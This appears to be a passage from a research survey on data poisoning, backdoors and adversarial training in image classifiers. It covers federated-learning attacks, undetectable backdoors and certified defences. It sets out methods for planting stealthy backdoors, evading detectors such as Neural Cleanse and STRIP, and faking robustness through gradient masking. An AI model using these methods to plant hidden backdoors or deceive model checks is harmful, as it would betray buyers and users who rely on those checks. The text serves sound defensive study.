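Pang and colleagues explain the leverage effect with geometry. In their model, the boundary between two classes is flat and the target lies at a distance h from it. Poisoning alone has to push the boundary out to the target, creating a bulge that they model as a spherical cap of height h. Any other input inside the cap also gets the wrong label, so they use the cap's volume to represent the damage.

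If the attacker moves the input a fraction z of the way to the boundary, the cap only has to be (1 − z)h high. Pang and colleagues prove that its volume always shrinks by a larger fraction than z. For a cap that is shallow compared with its sphere, in d dimensions, the ratio of the new volume V to the old one is about

$$\frac{V\big((1-z)h\big)}{V(h)} \approx (1-z)^{(d+1)/2}.$$

In 50 dimensions, moving the input 5% of the way removes about 73% of the volume. In the thousands of dimensions of an image, it would remove nearly all of it. The measured reduction on traffic signs was about half, which is roughly what the model predicts for 25 dimensions. If d is the number of pixel values, the model therefore predicts the right direction for the effect but greatly overstates its size. One possible reason is that real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could.

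### Using the same method to improve backdoors

Comparing two backdoor attacks isolates the benefit of joint planning better. TrojanNN, an earlier attack, computes a trigger and then retrains the model to respond to it. Pang and colleagues' attack alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the model. Both attacks change the model and the input, so they differ mainly in whether the attacker plans these changes together. On traffic signs, with a square trigger 0.4 times as wide as the image and 70% transparent, joint planning raised the success rate by 39 percentage points. The gain was 36 points on CIFAR-10, with a smaller and more opaque square.

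The attacker can also add terms to the objective that help the backdoor evade detectors. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small pattern. STRIP blends a suspect input with clean images and flags the input if the model's prediction stays confident, since a trigger tends to keep working after blending. Both detectors worked fairly well against TrojanNN but much worse against the improved version. Pang and colleagues combined the two detectors, but the result did only slightly better than STRIP alone.

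They also tried adversarial training as a way to clean models that an attacker had already poisoned for particular inputs. On skin lesions, this made the model much more robust to ordinary attacks. PGD succeeded less than 40% of the time with changes of up to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker's prepared inputs still succeeded almost 80% of the time, with changes only a thirtieth as large. A likely reason is that adversarial training searches around the training images, not the particular test images the attacker prepared. The experiment tested repairing a finished model, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer trains adversarially from the start.

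### A model that is robust until it sees a trigger

In the attacks above, the attacker's changes to the model make a chosen input or trigger more effective. *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) introduces a trigger that does not change the model's prediction by itself. It only disables the model's robustness, so the attacker must also add an adversarial perturbation.

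The attack works like this:

1. Train a standard model on clean images.
2. Add the trigger, a small white pattern, to some training images, and label them with the standard model's predictions, which are mostly correct.
3. Add the trigger to more images, use PGD to make the standard model misclassify them, and label them with its wrong predictions.
4. Train a new model adversarially on the clean images, and train it on the images with triggers as they are.

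The new model learns to imitate the standard model whenever it sees the trigger, and the imitation includes the standard model's weaknesses. Without the trigger, it behaves like an adversarially trained model. The attacker's images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. These are the accuracies of the finished models:

| Dataset | Unaltered images | Adversarial change only | Trigger and adversarial change | Trigger and change computed on another model |
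|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.07% | 90.79% | 1.27% | 10.76% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 82.13% | 69.80% | 2.49% | 7.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.29% | 39.82% | 0.27% | 1.37% |

The images in the third column also carried the trigger pattern, but in a random place, so the pattern seems to work only in its proper position.

Liu and colleagues explain the switch with a simple model of a network, in which an internal feature q combines simpler features pᵢ:

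$$q = \max\left(0,\ \sum_i w_i\,p_i - c\,s\right)$$

Here s is 1 when the trigger is absent and 0 when it is present. If c is large, the last term keeps q at zero on ordinary inputs. When q depends on non-robust features, the model therefore uses them only when the trigger is present. The trigger alone causes no errors because these features usually indicate the right label on an unaltered image. An adversarial change alone does little because it mostly affects features that the model isn't using.

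This is why the usual checks find nothing. A developer who measures the model's natural accuracy and its accuracy under PGD attack gets about the same scores as for an honest adversarially trained model. The detectors look for a pattern that forces a particular label, and this trigger doesn't force one. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged none of the ten classes. At a 2% false-alarm rate, STRIP missed every attacked CIFAR-10 image, although it had caught every image with an ordinary trigger in an earlier test. The combined detector of Pang and colleagues missed every attacked image on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues also adapted Neural Cleanse to search for patterns that leave accuracy intact but make the model fragile, and it still found nothing.

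The attacker has less control over which wrong label the model outputs. On CIFAR-10, the attack produced the attacker's chosen label between 52% and 87% of the time, depending on the class. On MNIST, the rate for one class was below 10%.

Liu and colleagues say that poisoning the data is enough to carry out this attack, but their training procedure seems to require more. The procedure searches for worst-case changes only around the clean images. A developer who trained adversarially on the whole dataset would also search around the images with triggers, which would probably weaken the effect. The attacker also uses the standard model's full set of confidences as labels, whereas most datasets give one class per image. The attack is therefore better suited to someone who runs the training, takes part in it or supplies the finished model than to an outsider who contributes images.

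### Does adversarial training make backdoors easier to plant?

These attackers build a backdoor into a model that is, or appears to be, robust. A separate question is whether adversarial training done in good faith helps or hinders an ordinary backdoor planted through poisoned data.

Weng, Lee and Wu reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that adversarial training makes backdoor attacks more successful. They put a small patch in the corner of some training images from one class and left the labels correct. They then trained one model normally and another adversarially, and measured how often the patch made each model assign test images from other classes to that class. Adversarial training raised this success rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet.

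The attacker also needed less poison under adversarial training. At a poisoning rate of 1% instead of 5%, the CIFAR-10 trigger worked 15.2% of the time under standard training and 88.9% under adversarial training. (The 5% may refer to the target class, since a single ImageNet class holds only about 0.1% of the images and the attacker couldn't take 5% of the whole dataset from it.) Weng and colleagues saw the same pattern with a method that trains networks to be provably robust, which raised the attack's success rate on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%.

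Their explanation is that an adversarially trained model relies on robust features, and a patch is a robust feature. As with Zhang and colleagues' stickers, adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 8/255 barely weakens a patch that changes pixels by far more than that.

Correct labels probably matter too. With correct labels, a standard model can fit the poisoned images using their ordinary content, including non-robust patterns, so it relies little on the patch. Adversarial training makes those patterns unreliable, so the patch becomes more useful. When the labels are wrong, the patch is the easiest way to fit the poisoned images, and even a standard model learns it. The attack's success rate is then already close to 100%, so adversarial training can't raise it much.

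The paper's NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer suggested saying, in similar terms, that robust models use different features and so more readily pick up triggers that agree with the label. The meta-reviewer also questioned whether "trade-off" is the best description. Another reviewer found the evidence for the cause too preliminary, since it consisted of one example of which pixels the models respond to. The other results don't fully link vulnerability to backdoors with robustness either. On CIFAR-10, adding denoising layers without adversarial training raised the trigger's success rate to 99.6% while robust accuracy stayed at zero.

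### The reply: it depends on the trigger and the training

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the size and kind of change that adversarial training allows. With the usual ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, backdoor success rose, as Weng and colleagues had found, but only up to a point. At a training budget of 12/255, natural accuracy was about 80% and a clean-label checkerboard patch worked 100% of the time. At 16/255, natural accuracy fell to about 70% and the patch almost never worked.

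Even a perturbation of 16/255 is far too small to erase a checkerboard, so the containment argument can't explain this drop. Perhaps training becomes so difficult at this budget that the network no longer learns a pattern found in only 0.5% of the images. The change between neighbouring budgets is also sudden enough that the runs should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

Spatial adversarial training was much more effective against patches. It raises the loss by moving pixels slightly rather than changing their colour values, which distorts a small pattern. It cut the checkerboard trigger's success rate to 3.0%, with a natural accuracy of 84.2%. Random distortions that reduced accuracy by about the same amount left the success rate at 45.0%, so it is important to search for distortions that raise the loss. When the trigger was a picture blended faintly into the whole image, spatial training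 reduced its success rate only to about 80%, but ordinary ℓ∞ training with a budget of 4/255 stopped it.

These are results from both papers on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | Adversarial training | Success, standard training | Success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3-pixel patch (Weng and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| Single pixel (Weng and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 31.1% | 69.8% |
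| Patch with the blue removed (Weng and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 33.5% | 72.4% |
| Watermark (Weng and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| Checkerboard patch (Gao and colleagues) | Spatial | 100% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture (Gao and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 98.5% | 4.6% |

A developer doesn't know which trigger an attacker will use, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial training with ℓ∞ training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average success rate of seven backdoors from 97.2% to 2.4%, and none worked more than 6% of the time. Natural accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate fell to 5.5%, though one trigger still worked 22.9% of the time. Natural accuracy there fell from 75.9% to 56.2%. A competing defence that repairs the model after training kept natural accuracy higher on CIFAR-10, at 88.2%, but it needs some clean data, and the backdoors still succeeded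 7.8% of the time on average.

Much of the dispute arises because the two groups asked different questions. Weng and colleagues ask what happens when a developer wants robustness to adversarial examples at 8/255 but doesn't know that the training data contains a clean-label backdoor. Gao and colleagues ask whether some form of adversarial training can stop backdoors. For patches at the usual training budget, Gao and colleagues' own ℓ∞ results support Weng and colleagues' warning. Gao and colleagues' combined defence uses an ℓ∞ budget of only 2/255, and they don't report robust accuracy, so it remains open whether a model can keep the usual robustness to adversarial examples and also resist backdoors.

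The results for the watermark and the blended picture are harder to reconcile. Both are overlays, yet ℓ∞ training slightly helped the watermark attack and almost completely stopped the blended-picture attack. Weng and colleagues kept the correct labels on the watermarked images, while Gao and colleagues relabelled the images they had blended the picture into. The overlays may also differ in strength. An experiment that changed one factor at a time would show which matters.

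*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) adds a case that favours the attacker, a backdoor whose trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation, the kind of change that adversarial training should handle best. On CIFAR-10 with three architectures, adversarial training greatly increased robust accuracy but didn't reduce the trigger's success. The warning from Weng and colleagues has also become better known than the reply by Gao and colleagues. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) sums up the field as finding that robustness to some adversarial attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors, and the five studies it cites there don't include the reply.

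### What this means for other defences

Gao and colleagues also tried to break adversarial training with an adapted attack. They altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images so that a patch absent from the training data would act as a trigger at test time. The attack used gradient matching and repeatedly applied adversarial training to the model used to craft the poisons. With a poison budget of 16/255, the trigger worked 48.7% of the time against standard training and 2.5% of the time against adversarial training at the usual budget of 8/255.

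This fits the doubt about whether Zhang and colleagues' targeted attack would work at 8/255, but doesn't settle it. Making a trigger work on many images is harder than changing how the model classifies a single image, and Zhang and colleagues poisoned four times as much of the data. Gao and colleagues suggest their attack may have failed because the nested optimization problem is hard to solve, in which case a better method could still succeed.

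Weng and colleagues report that adversarial training also affects defences designed for backdoors. Two of these defences look for poisoned images by their unusual internal representations and remove them before the final training. With 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, wrong labels and standard training, 82% and 100% of the removed images were poisoned. With correct labels and adversarial training, the figures were about 50% and 48%. Because both the labels and the training changed, this comparison doesn't show that adversarial training caused the decline.

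By contrast, Neural Cleanse worked better on adversarially trained models when it was used to find a trigger and train the model to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of a complex watermark from 99.7% to 39.3% after standard training, and from 92.7% to 1.2% after adversarial training. The labels differ in the same way here. Weng and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse as a quick defense against both kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues' trigger defeats this combination because it switches off robustness without forcing a label that Neural Cleanse could detect.

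### Why attacks carry over between models

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use one analysis to explain when poisons and adversarial examples computed on a crafting model also work on the victim's. For an adversarial example, let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the same gradient for the crafting model. With a small ℓ2 test budget, the attacker moves the input by the full budget in the direction of ĝ. The victim's loss then rises by about

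$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon_{\text{test}}\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|} = \epsilon_{\text{test}}\,\|g\|\cos\varphi,$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. An attack carries over well if the victim has a steep loss and the gradients point in similar directions. If the crafting model is the victim's own model, cos φ is 1 and the attack does the most it can.

For untargeted poisoning, the same reasoning applies to the victim's loss on clean validation data. The gradient now has to show how moving a training point x changes that loss through the trained parameters:

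$$\nabla_x L_{\text{val}} = -\left(\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\right)\left(\nabla_\theta^2 L_{\text{train}}\right)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$$

The first two factors give the change in the parameters when x changes slightly, and the last gives the effect of that change on the validation loss. Computing the inverse is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large network.

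Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the stability of the crafting model's loss. If the loss would change a lot were the model trained on another sample of the same data, the attacker may find a weakness that exists only in that model. Simpler, more heavily regularized models tend to have more stable losses, so they usually work better for crafting attacks. They are also harder to attack, because their gradients are smaller. Experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces support these conclusions for both adversarial examples and poisoning.

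The backdoored model of Liu and colleagues behaves like a standard model when the trigger is present, so its gradients probably align with those of other standard models. This would explain why adversarial perturbations computed on a separate standard model succeed against it. Poor gradient alignment may also be why poisons crafted on a standard model often fail against an adversarially trained one.

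The protective effect of small gradients is compatible with the findings of Weng and colleagues, even though adversarial training also reduces gradients. The analysis covers only small changes that an attacker computes by following gradients, and untargeted poisoning that raises the average loss. A backdoor patch is a large, fixed pattern that the model learns as a feature, so a model can respond strongly to the patch even if it responds weakly to every small change.

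### What the attacker doesn't know

Most tests of transfer vary only the victim's architecture or learning method. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, argue that this makes attackers look stronger than they are. They describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials give the paper its title:

- **Features:** which properties of the input the attacker knows the model uses.
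- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learning method and its settings.
- **Instances:** which training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can actually change.

In malware detection, limits on what an attacker knows differ from limits on what they can change. A company may keep some features secret, such as a file's reputation score, and train its detector on private examples. The attacker can add harmless code to a file but can't remove the code that does the damage.

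Suciu and colleagues built a targeted clean-label attack, StingRay, to work within such limits. It starts from examples that resemble the target and already have the label the attacker wants. It changes some of their features to bring them closer to the target, and discards any examples that noticeably harm the model's other predictions. The attacker keeps adding examples until the model they use to craft the attack misclassifies the target. StingRay worked on an image classifier, a malware detector and two systems that predict security incidents, including when the attacker had only partial knowledge. Under the same limits, an existing method for making adversarial examples transferred less well than earlier tests had suggested.

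For images, the attacker also has to choose how to measure similarity to the target. StingRay compares images by their representations inside a neural network. Early layers are more alike across networks, so poisons based on them transfer better to other models, but they require larger changes to the images. Later layers allow smaller changes, but the poisons may work only on the model used to craft them. Suciu and colleagues chose the third hidden layer as a compromise.

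By this standard, the tests of attacks on adversarial training have been fairly easy. Crafting Zhang and colleagues' targeted poison on a different sample of images, or with the wrong training budget, would show how much the attack depends on knowing the actual training images and budget.

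## What can an attacker do who takes part in the training itself?

An attacker who takes part in training can change the model's parameters directly, while one who only supplies data has to predict how someone else's training will respond to it. Two common arrangements give an attacker this direct access. In federated learning, many parties train one model together. In outsourced training, a firm trains the model and delivers it finished.

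### Adversarial training across many parties

Useful data often sits on many separate devices or in institutions that won't share it. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, describe federated learning as a way to train a shared model without bringing that data together. Training runs in rounds:

1. A server sends the current model Gᵗ to the participants, or clients.
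2. Each client i trains it on its own data and returns the new parameters Uᵢ.
3. The server combines them, usually as a weighted average:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \sum_i \frac{1}{\gamma_i}\left(U_i - G^t\right)$$

With 40 equal clients, every γᵢ is 40. For adversarial training, each client runs PGD on its own images against its own copy of the model. The server never receives the images, so it can't check that a client did this honestly.

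When a server simply averages its clients' updates, a single dishonest client can exaggerate its update until it outweighs all the others. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) used this in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* to make a shared model misclassify chosen inputs. Servers can respond with robust aggregation, such as taking the median of the clients' values for each parameter, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging.

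### A model that only looks robust

The median is safe only while honest clients are the majority in a round, and large systems use only a few clients per round. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) simulated 500 clients, of which 175 (35%) were malicious, and drew five for each round. With these numbers, attackers hold at least three of the five places in about 23% of rounds. With 25 malicious clients, this would still happen in about one round in a thousand.

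The attackers wait until the model is nearly finished and they have a majority, then replace it with their own. The server tests each new model on held-out images, both unaltered and attacked with PGD, so the replacement has to pass both tests. Zizzo and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

Attackers who take part in training can hide the model's gradient with defensive distillation, a technique first proposed as a defence. During training, they divide the class scores by a large number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities, and the network learns larger scores to compensate. They then deliver the model without the division. Its probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The attackers restore the temperature to compute their own adversarial examples, which also work on the delivered model.

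The other way is to train the model adversarially but plant a backdoor triggered by faint vertical stripes. The stripes stay within the perturbation budget used in training, so the model should be able to withstand them.

| Dataset and model | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, honest | 98.78% | 92.03% | 91.4% |
| MNIST, distilled | 97.23% | 95.22% | 0% |
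| MNIST, backdoored | 98.81% | 94.10% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, honest | 72.71% | 40.24% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 78.35% | 44.17% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, backdoored | 74.70% | 32.47% | 41.0% |

The last column shows the defence that Zizzo and colleagues propose. The server computes bounds on the model's output for every possible change within a budget, which can prove that no such change alters the label. Hiding the gradient doesn't defeat this check. The proofs succeed only at small budgets, 0.1 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. At the full budgets used for PGD, 0.25 and 8/255, even the honest models have a certified accuracy of zero, so the server also tracks a loss computed from the same bounds. On MNIST at the full budget, this loss was about 33 for the honest model, 202 for the backdoored one and 44,000 for the distilled one. The server skips a round if any accuracy score falls below 90%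 of its previous value or if this loss changes by more than 10%.

An attacker who knows which images the server certifies can try to train the model to pass on those images and stay weak on the rest. On MNIST, this actually made the model more robust as the number of certified images grew. With 500 images, half the number the server used, the attacker had found no solution after 72 hours. On CIFAR-10, the attempt never produced a working model, though a larger network might have met both goals.

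Simpler checks might have caught some of these models. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so it would probably have exposed the distilled models. The backdoored CIFAR-10 model's score under PGD is less than 90% of the honest model's, so it would have failed the ordinary test too. The backdoored MNIST model is the best argument for certification, since it scores higher than the honest model on both ordinary tests.

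### Undoing robustness

*Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies clients who want the shared model to lose all its robustness. These clients have the same goal as a stability attack but pursue it through the model's parameters.

Suppose the attackers already have a non-robust model R. When training is nearly finished, honest clients return almost the same parameters they received. A single attacker j can then send

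$$U_j \approx G^t + \gamma_j\left(R - G^t\right),$$

and averaging divides the exaggerated change by γⱼ, which leaves R as the new shared model. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 40 clients, one attacker (2.5% of the total) cut robust accuracy from 42.7% to 0.4%. Natural accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0%.

The attackers can make R from the robust model that the server sends them. A small group trains this model together for ten rounds. In the first five, they perturb half of their images with PGD and label each perturbed image with the model's wrong prediction for it. After that they train on ordinary images, which restores natural accuracy. The model quickly loses its robustness. With very few attackers, it also loses natural accuracy, because they have too little data between them.

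Robust aggregation stops the one-step version. Robust accuracy was 42.3% with a trimmed mean and 41.6% with the median, close to the result without an attack. So Kim and colleagues had several attackers push towards R in small steps over many rounds. Robust and non-robust models turn out to be similar in most layers, and moving gradually from one to the other lowers robust accuracy steadily while natural accuracy stays high. These are the robust accuracies after 20 rounds of attack:

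| Attackers, out of 40 | Values trimmed at each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 12.1% | 23.7% |

In every row, the attackers outnumber the values the server trims at one end, so trimming can't remove all of the attackers' values. The hybrid defence uses the median for the five of the 21 layers where robust and non-robust models differ most, and a trimmed mean for the rest. It helps, but robust accuracy still falls by almost half or more.

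Using the median throughout works much better. The attackers needed more than half of the clients to defeat it, though smaller groups reduced robustness slightly. But when only 15 of the 40 clients had the computing power to generate adversarial examples, robustness under the median fell by 20% even without an attack. The median probably reflected the updates of the majority, who were training without adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues also object that the median exposes individual clients' updates to the server, and they treat the trimmed mean as more private. That distinction is doubtful, because the server also has to sort the clients' values to compute a trimmed mean.

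Clients who send parameters have far more influence than people who contribute images. In the mixed-data experiment by Tao and colleagues, poisoning 20% of the images barely changed robust accuracy, whereas here an eighth of the clients could reduce it almost to zero.

A server can easily detect the attack if it has its own test images and runs PGD on them. Zizzo and colleagues' server would reject a sudden replacement, but its rule compares each round only with the one before. An attacker who stayed just inside the 10% limit could lower robust accuracy from 43% to about 5% in 20 rounds. Zizzo and colleagues assume that attackers can't coordinate across rounds in this way. A fixed minimum score would stop this gradual decline.

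### When a supplier does all the training

A firm that trains the whole model has no other participants to outvote. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest supplier could sell applicants advice on which digits to change so that the model approves them. The bank would like to test for this before using the model.

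In their definition, an honest training algorithm produces a classifier h. The supplier's algorithm produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the supplier can take any input x and quickly find a nearby x′ that h̃ labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right| \le \text{a negligible amount}.$$

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n, a number that sets the level of security. A quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. The tester may know exactly how the backdoor works but does not know the key.

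Undetectability has two versions. In the black-box version, the test can use only the model's outputs on chosen inputs. In the white-box version, it can also use all the parameters and the training data.

### Why testing can't establish robustness

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The supplier attaches a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, which practically never happens by chance, the model gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, it gives its ordinary answer. To use the backdoor, the supplier writes a valid signature into a small part of the input, such as the least significant digits.

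This works for any classifier, even a perfectly robust one, and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. After the supplier adds the backdoor, every input has an adversarial example close by. But a tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, so PGD, AutoAttack and every other efficient search will almost certainly give the same results on both. A buyer can still measure resistance to known attacks, but can't conclude from it that no adversarial examples exist.

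A buyer who inspects the parameters might notice the signature checker. The white-box construction has nothing of this kind to notice. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of the network is random and only the second is trained. Each feature is

$$\phi(x) = \cos\left(2\pi\left(\langle g, x\rangle + b\right)\right),$$

where g is a list of normally distributed random numbers and b is a random shift. The classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of many such features. The supplier picks a secret key k and draws each g so that ⟨g, k⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

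$$\phi(x+k) \approx -\phi(x).$$

All the features change sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the label flips unless the sum was almost zero. The supplier tampers only with the random numbers and can train the weights honestly on the client's own data.

To detect it, a tester would have to distinguish these values of g from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an efficient test could also be used to solve certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. They assume these problems are hard even for quantum computers. A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of a more common type, relies on the assumption that it is hard to detect a faint signal confined to a few coordinates of random data.

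White-box undetectability would also limit robustness certification. An efficient certifier that never wrongly certifies a model as robust cannot certify the backdoored model. It must also almost always decline to certify the honestly trained one, because otherwise its output could be used to distinguish the two.

That conclusion holds only if the honestly trained model is robust, and models that use random Fourier features probably aren't. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the lattice-based construction than the key provides. The same search must also succeed on honestly trained models, since otherwise it could be used to tell them apart from backdoored ones. The supplier's model is therefore no more vulnerable to a capable attacker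 than the honest one. The signature construction does produce a vulnerable model that looks the same as a robust one, but only to a tester who doesn't recognise the signature checker in the parameters.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to suppliers and doesn't show that someone who only poisons data can plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that such attempts would usually leave detectable traces. The white-box results cover networks with a single hidden layer of random features, not deep networks that learn all their layers.

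The size of the change also differs from what image researchers test. The lattice-based key alters few coordinates, but it changes each by about 2 on average, in units where the random weights have a standard deviation of 1. Whether anyone would notice depends on the scale of the data. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can also steal the key by subtracting one from the other, then use it on any other input. The signature construction doesn't have this problem, because old signatures don't help anyone forge new ones.

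In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the lattice-based backdoor with standard numerical software, so planting it requires no special cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between honest and backdoored models, which fits the theorem but can't confirm it, since a better test might find one.

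*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to ordinary image classifiers by hiding a sparse signal in the final layers and covering it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture. Three detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance. The proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had the same kind of noise added, but an honest supplier wouldn't normally add that noise. The backdoor lowered natural accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points, while the noisy clean model is supposed to give the same answers as the original. A buyer who knew the original accuracy could use the drop to test for a backdoor, so the guarantee may not mean much for networks of this size.

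Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for certain deep networks with a fixed random first layer. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the honest and backdoored versions apart, and nobody without the key can efficiently produce the adversarial examples it makes possible. But these are a different kind of adversarial example, in which two very different inputs get almost the same output. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another approach, which turns the network into a logical circuit, hides the backdoor in it by cryptographic scrambling and turns the circuit back into a network. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this approach far from practical, partly because the honest models would need scrambled circuits too.

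### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer could demand cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. This fails against the white-box backdoor unless the buyer also controls the random numbers, by supplying them or having several servers generate them jointly. It also doesn't suit a buyer who is paying for expertise and has no procedure to specify.

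Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make any network immune to further training by running three copies and taking a majority vote. A small change to any single parameter affects at most one vote, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent changes nothing. However, a buyer who saw only zero gradients would have good reason to be suspicious. Against the backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues, fine-tuning reduced the trigger's success in some settings, but not reliably.

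Another defence is to average the model's outputs over many randomly altered copies of each input. If the correct answers vary smoothly with the input, this removes any backdoor triggered by input changes much smaller than the random ones. A supplier who knows the amount of randomness can design the backdoor to use larger changes, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one.

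Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid that neighbourhood. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. To get the output at x, the defender does the following:

1. Pick two random points on a line through x, in such a way that each point on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere among the possible inputs.
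2. Ask the model for its outputs at those points, and extend the straight line through them to x.
3. Repeat, and take the median.

The supplier can corrupt the model's outputs near an input x, but the buyer rarely queries the model there. The model must be right on most inputs, which the buyer can check with a random sample. The error grows roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions, but the number of queries does not grow with it.

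The 2024 paper gives similar methods for polynomials and for some simple logical rules, including small decision trees. All of them rely on knowing what kind of rule connects inputs to correct outputs. Photo labels don't follow any rule this simple, so these methods don't yet help someone who has bought an image classifier.

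## What can be guaranteed when training data and test inputs may both be attacked?

Because backdoors can be undetectable, a buyer can't establish a model's robustness by testing it, so anyone who needs assurance needs a proof. Most such proofs, called certificates, take the finished model as given and cover only changes to the test input, as those of Zizzo and colleagues do. A few also cover changes to the training data, but so far only for small models, tiny changes or small numbers of altered examples.

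### Certifying a finished model

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one that answers by vote. To classify an image, the developer makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Write p_A for the share of copies that get the winning label and p_B for the share that get the runner-up. No change to the image with an ℓ2 size below

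$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. This r is the certified radius. The proof works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much.

Suppose σ is 0.25, with colour values running from 0 to 1, and the vote is 90% to 10%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and the radius is 0.32. A vote of 99% to 1% would give 0.58, and a vote of 60% to 40% only 0.06. These radii are well short of the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, since changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount has an ℓ2 size of 1.74. In practice the developer estimates the vote shares from a finite number of copies, so there is a small, known chance that a certificate is wrong.

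The underlying classifier has to classify noisy images accurately. The simplest way to train it is Gaussian augmentation, which adds noise to the training images. SmoothAdv uses adversarial training against the smoothed classifier, and MACER adds a term to the loss that rewards a larger radius.

### Poison that shrinks the radius

Poisons designed for standard training hardly affect these methods. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, tried one that cut a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on its target class from 92.7% to 0.4%. With Gaussian augmentation, accuracy on that class was 88.4%, almost the same as with clean data. They then designed a poison to attack the radius itself:

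$$\min_{\|p_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{poison}}} \bar r(\theta^*), \qquad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta\ L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,\ D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}})$$

Here r̄ is the average certified radius over clean images of one target class, counting misclassified images as zero, and L_robust is the loss of the victim's training method. The attacker alters only training images of the target class and leaves their labels correct.

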